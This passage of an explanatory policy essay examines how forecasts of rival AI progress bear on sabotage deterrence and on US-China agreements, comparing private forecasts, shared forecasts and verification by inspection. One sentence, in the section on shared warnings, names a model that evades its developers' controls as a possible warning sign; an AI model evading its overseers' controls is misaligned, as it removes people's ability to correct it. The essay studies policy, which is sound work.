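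Suppose *q* starts at 5% and the forecaster from the example raises an alarm. Because real threats are rare, as with the coup detector earlier, *q* rises to only 12%. That would be too low to justify the missile strike but high enough to justify the cyberattack, even though 88% of such alarms would be false. Sabotage with a low *K* is therefore especially dangerous when the forecaster is poor. The danger increases if officials underestimate *K* because they expect nobody to trace the attack.

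Better information about a rival's technology could also trigger an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that an adversary of the United States may doubt that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability of all three, *q*, is 12.5%. If a forecaster raises the first two to 90% each, *q* rises to 40.5% and crosses the threshold for the missile strike, even though the adversary's view of American intentions hasn't changed.

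Patell and Guest therefore think that uncertainty makes reassurance easier, since the United States may only need to keep an adversary's fear below the level at which it would attack. Reassurance becomes much harder if the adversary is sure that the United States will become dominant, because nobody could hold a dominant United States to its promises.

The case for MAIM is that the threat of sabotage could slow the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that mutual deterrence would hold back each side's own project as well as its rival's. Good forecasts would help, because two governments that could see neither was close to AGI would have no reason to strike. Past attacks on nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea show that states do sabotage technology they fear.

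But a rival that expects sabotage at a certain threshold has reason to hide its progress, protect its data centres, or hurry past the threshold before anyone notices. Hiding progress makes forecasts less accurate, and protecting data centres removes the milder ways to stop the rival. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The threshold may also be impossible to see. CNAS recommends tracking the inputs to advanced AI and rehearsing when the United States might intervene against China, but acknowledges that human-level AI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment.

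The forecaster would also have to judge whether the rival is planning sabotage of its own. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that what leaders believe about AI matters more for deterrence than what it can do. He adds that China might prefer to let the United States develop advanced AI first and then copy it, in which case attacking the American project would defeat China's purpose. Mueller also thinks that even very advanced AI may struggle to predict decisions to go to war, because they depend on many factors and there are few past cases to learn from. If so, relying on such predictions to decide when to strike first would be reckless.

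### Private forecasts, shared forecasts and verification

An agreement to limit AI raises the same question as the worked example, because each side wants to comply only if the other probably will. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, and that this confidence doesn't require trust. A government could try to gain it from a private forecast, a forecast shared with the rival, or verification by inspection and monitoring.

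The table compares the three using invented error rates and the assumption that sharing a forecast lets a restrained rival clear up two-thirds of the false alarms, for example by showing that a suspicious data centre serves hospitals. The last two columns give the value of each choice to a rival that would get −4 if it alone held back.

| Method | Detects racing | False alarms | Both hold back, if the rival does so 60% of the time | Rival's value from holding back | Rival's value from racing |
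|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private forecast | 80% | 30% | 42% | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Shared forecast | 80% | 10% | 54% | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Verification | 95% | 2% | 59% | 2.86 | 1.05 |

If the forecast were kept private, this rival would race, so the 42% would not last. The other two methods give the rival good reason to hold back. The real error rates are unknown, but the comparison shows why giving the rival a way to answer a false alarm could help more than a slightly better forecaster.

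A government can get a private forecast immediately, without its rival's consent, and can use secret evidence without revealing the source. Keeping the forecast private also avoids telling both sides that the race is close. But the rival can't correct a mistake it never hears about. The forecaster also can't deter the rival from racing if the rival doesn't know the forecaster exists.

In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues for sharing on the grounds that the greatest danger comes from the long period in which states are unsure of one another's AI capabilities and intentions. Kreps suggests that governments and companies build separate simulation systems but agree on common assumptions and formats. Rivals could then compare the effects they each expect from a sanction or blockade without having to open up their systems. Kreps also sees an advantage in different systems giving similar answers,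 because shared expectations could prevent misunderstandings.

That is plausible for the consequences of public moves, since two governments that expect a blockade to escalate may both avoid one. It is much less convincing for secret programmes. A rival that is racing can answer an alarm with a false explanation, and may learn from the alarm's details what to hide next time. A government might also share a misleading forecast to frighten or calm its rival. Kreps concedes that an open state could end up at a disadvantage against a secretive rival. Under the 2023 model, greater openness about capabilities could make a close and decisive race more dangerous even if everyone is honest.

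Governments could reduce these problems by sharing warnings about AI itself instead of forecasts about each other. Wagman proposes a pact with agreed warning signs and enforceable measures to slow development. One sign might be a model that evades its developers' controls, which would give both sides a reason to slow down without revealing who was ahead.

With verification, states can observe some of what they would otherwise have to forecast about a rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists inspections, cameras inside data centres, satellite and infrared images, and records from suppliers of specialised equipment as ways to check compliance. Inspectors could also check building plans for hidden rooms. Splitting a project among many small sites would make it harder to find, but whistleblowers and records that trace each chip from factory to user could still expose it.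 Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, report that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical inspections can often take their place.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that inspection is poorly suited to AI. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so inspectors might need to examine algorithms, training data and plans for using a model. Such inspections could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses, which few governments would accept. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's other forces. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI.

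Their objection is strong against inspecting the models themselves, but weaker against checking where the chips are and how much computing they do. The Cold War offers a precedent for limited checks. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet opposition to on-site inspections held up arms control until the early 1970s, when the two sides agreed to rely on satellites and other remote methods. The paper suggests that AI inspectors could examine a few randomly chosen chips or racks to check that nobody had tampered with remote monitoring equipment.

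Unlike forecasting, verification also requires political agreement. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, which had not been held since 2024. But by mid-September, delays meant that AI had to share a meeting with trade and other issues, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The two countries set up a dialogue later that month, but it is far from an inspection system.

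A forecast could help negotiators decide which agreement to attempt. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the weaker side gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leadership are high, the pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap between the two sides. A government that misjudges the gap could therefore offer a deal that its rival has no reason to keep.

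Inspectors can check compliance without revealing the gap in capability between rivals. If an agreement limited the computation used to train any one model, they could confirm that a training run stayed below the limit and not report how capable the model was. Each side would learn whether the other was keeping its promise, which makes restraint easier, but not that the two were nearly level.
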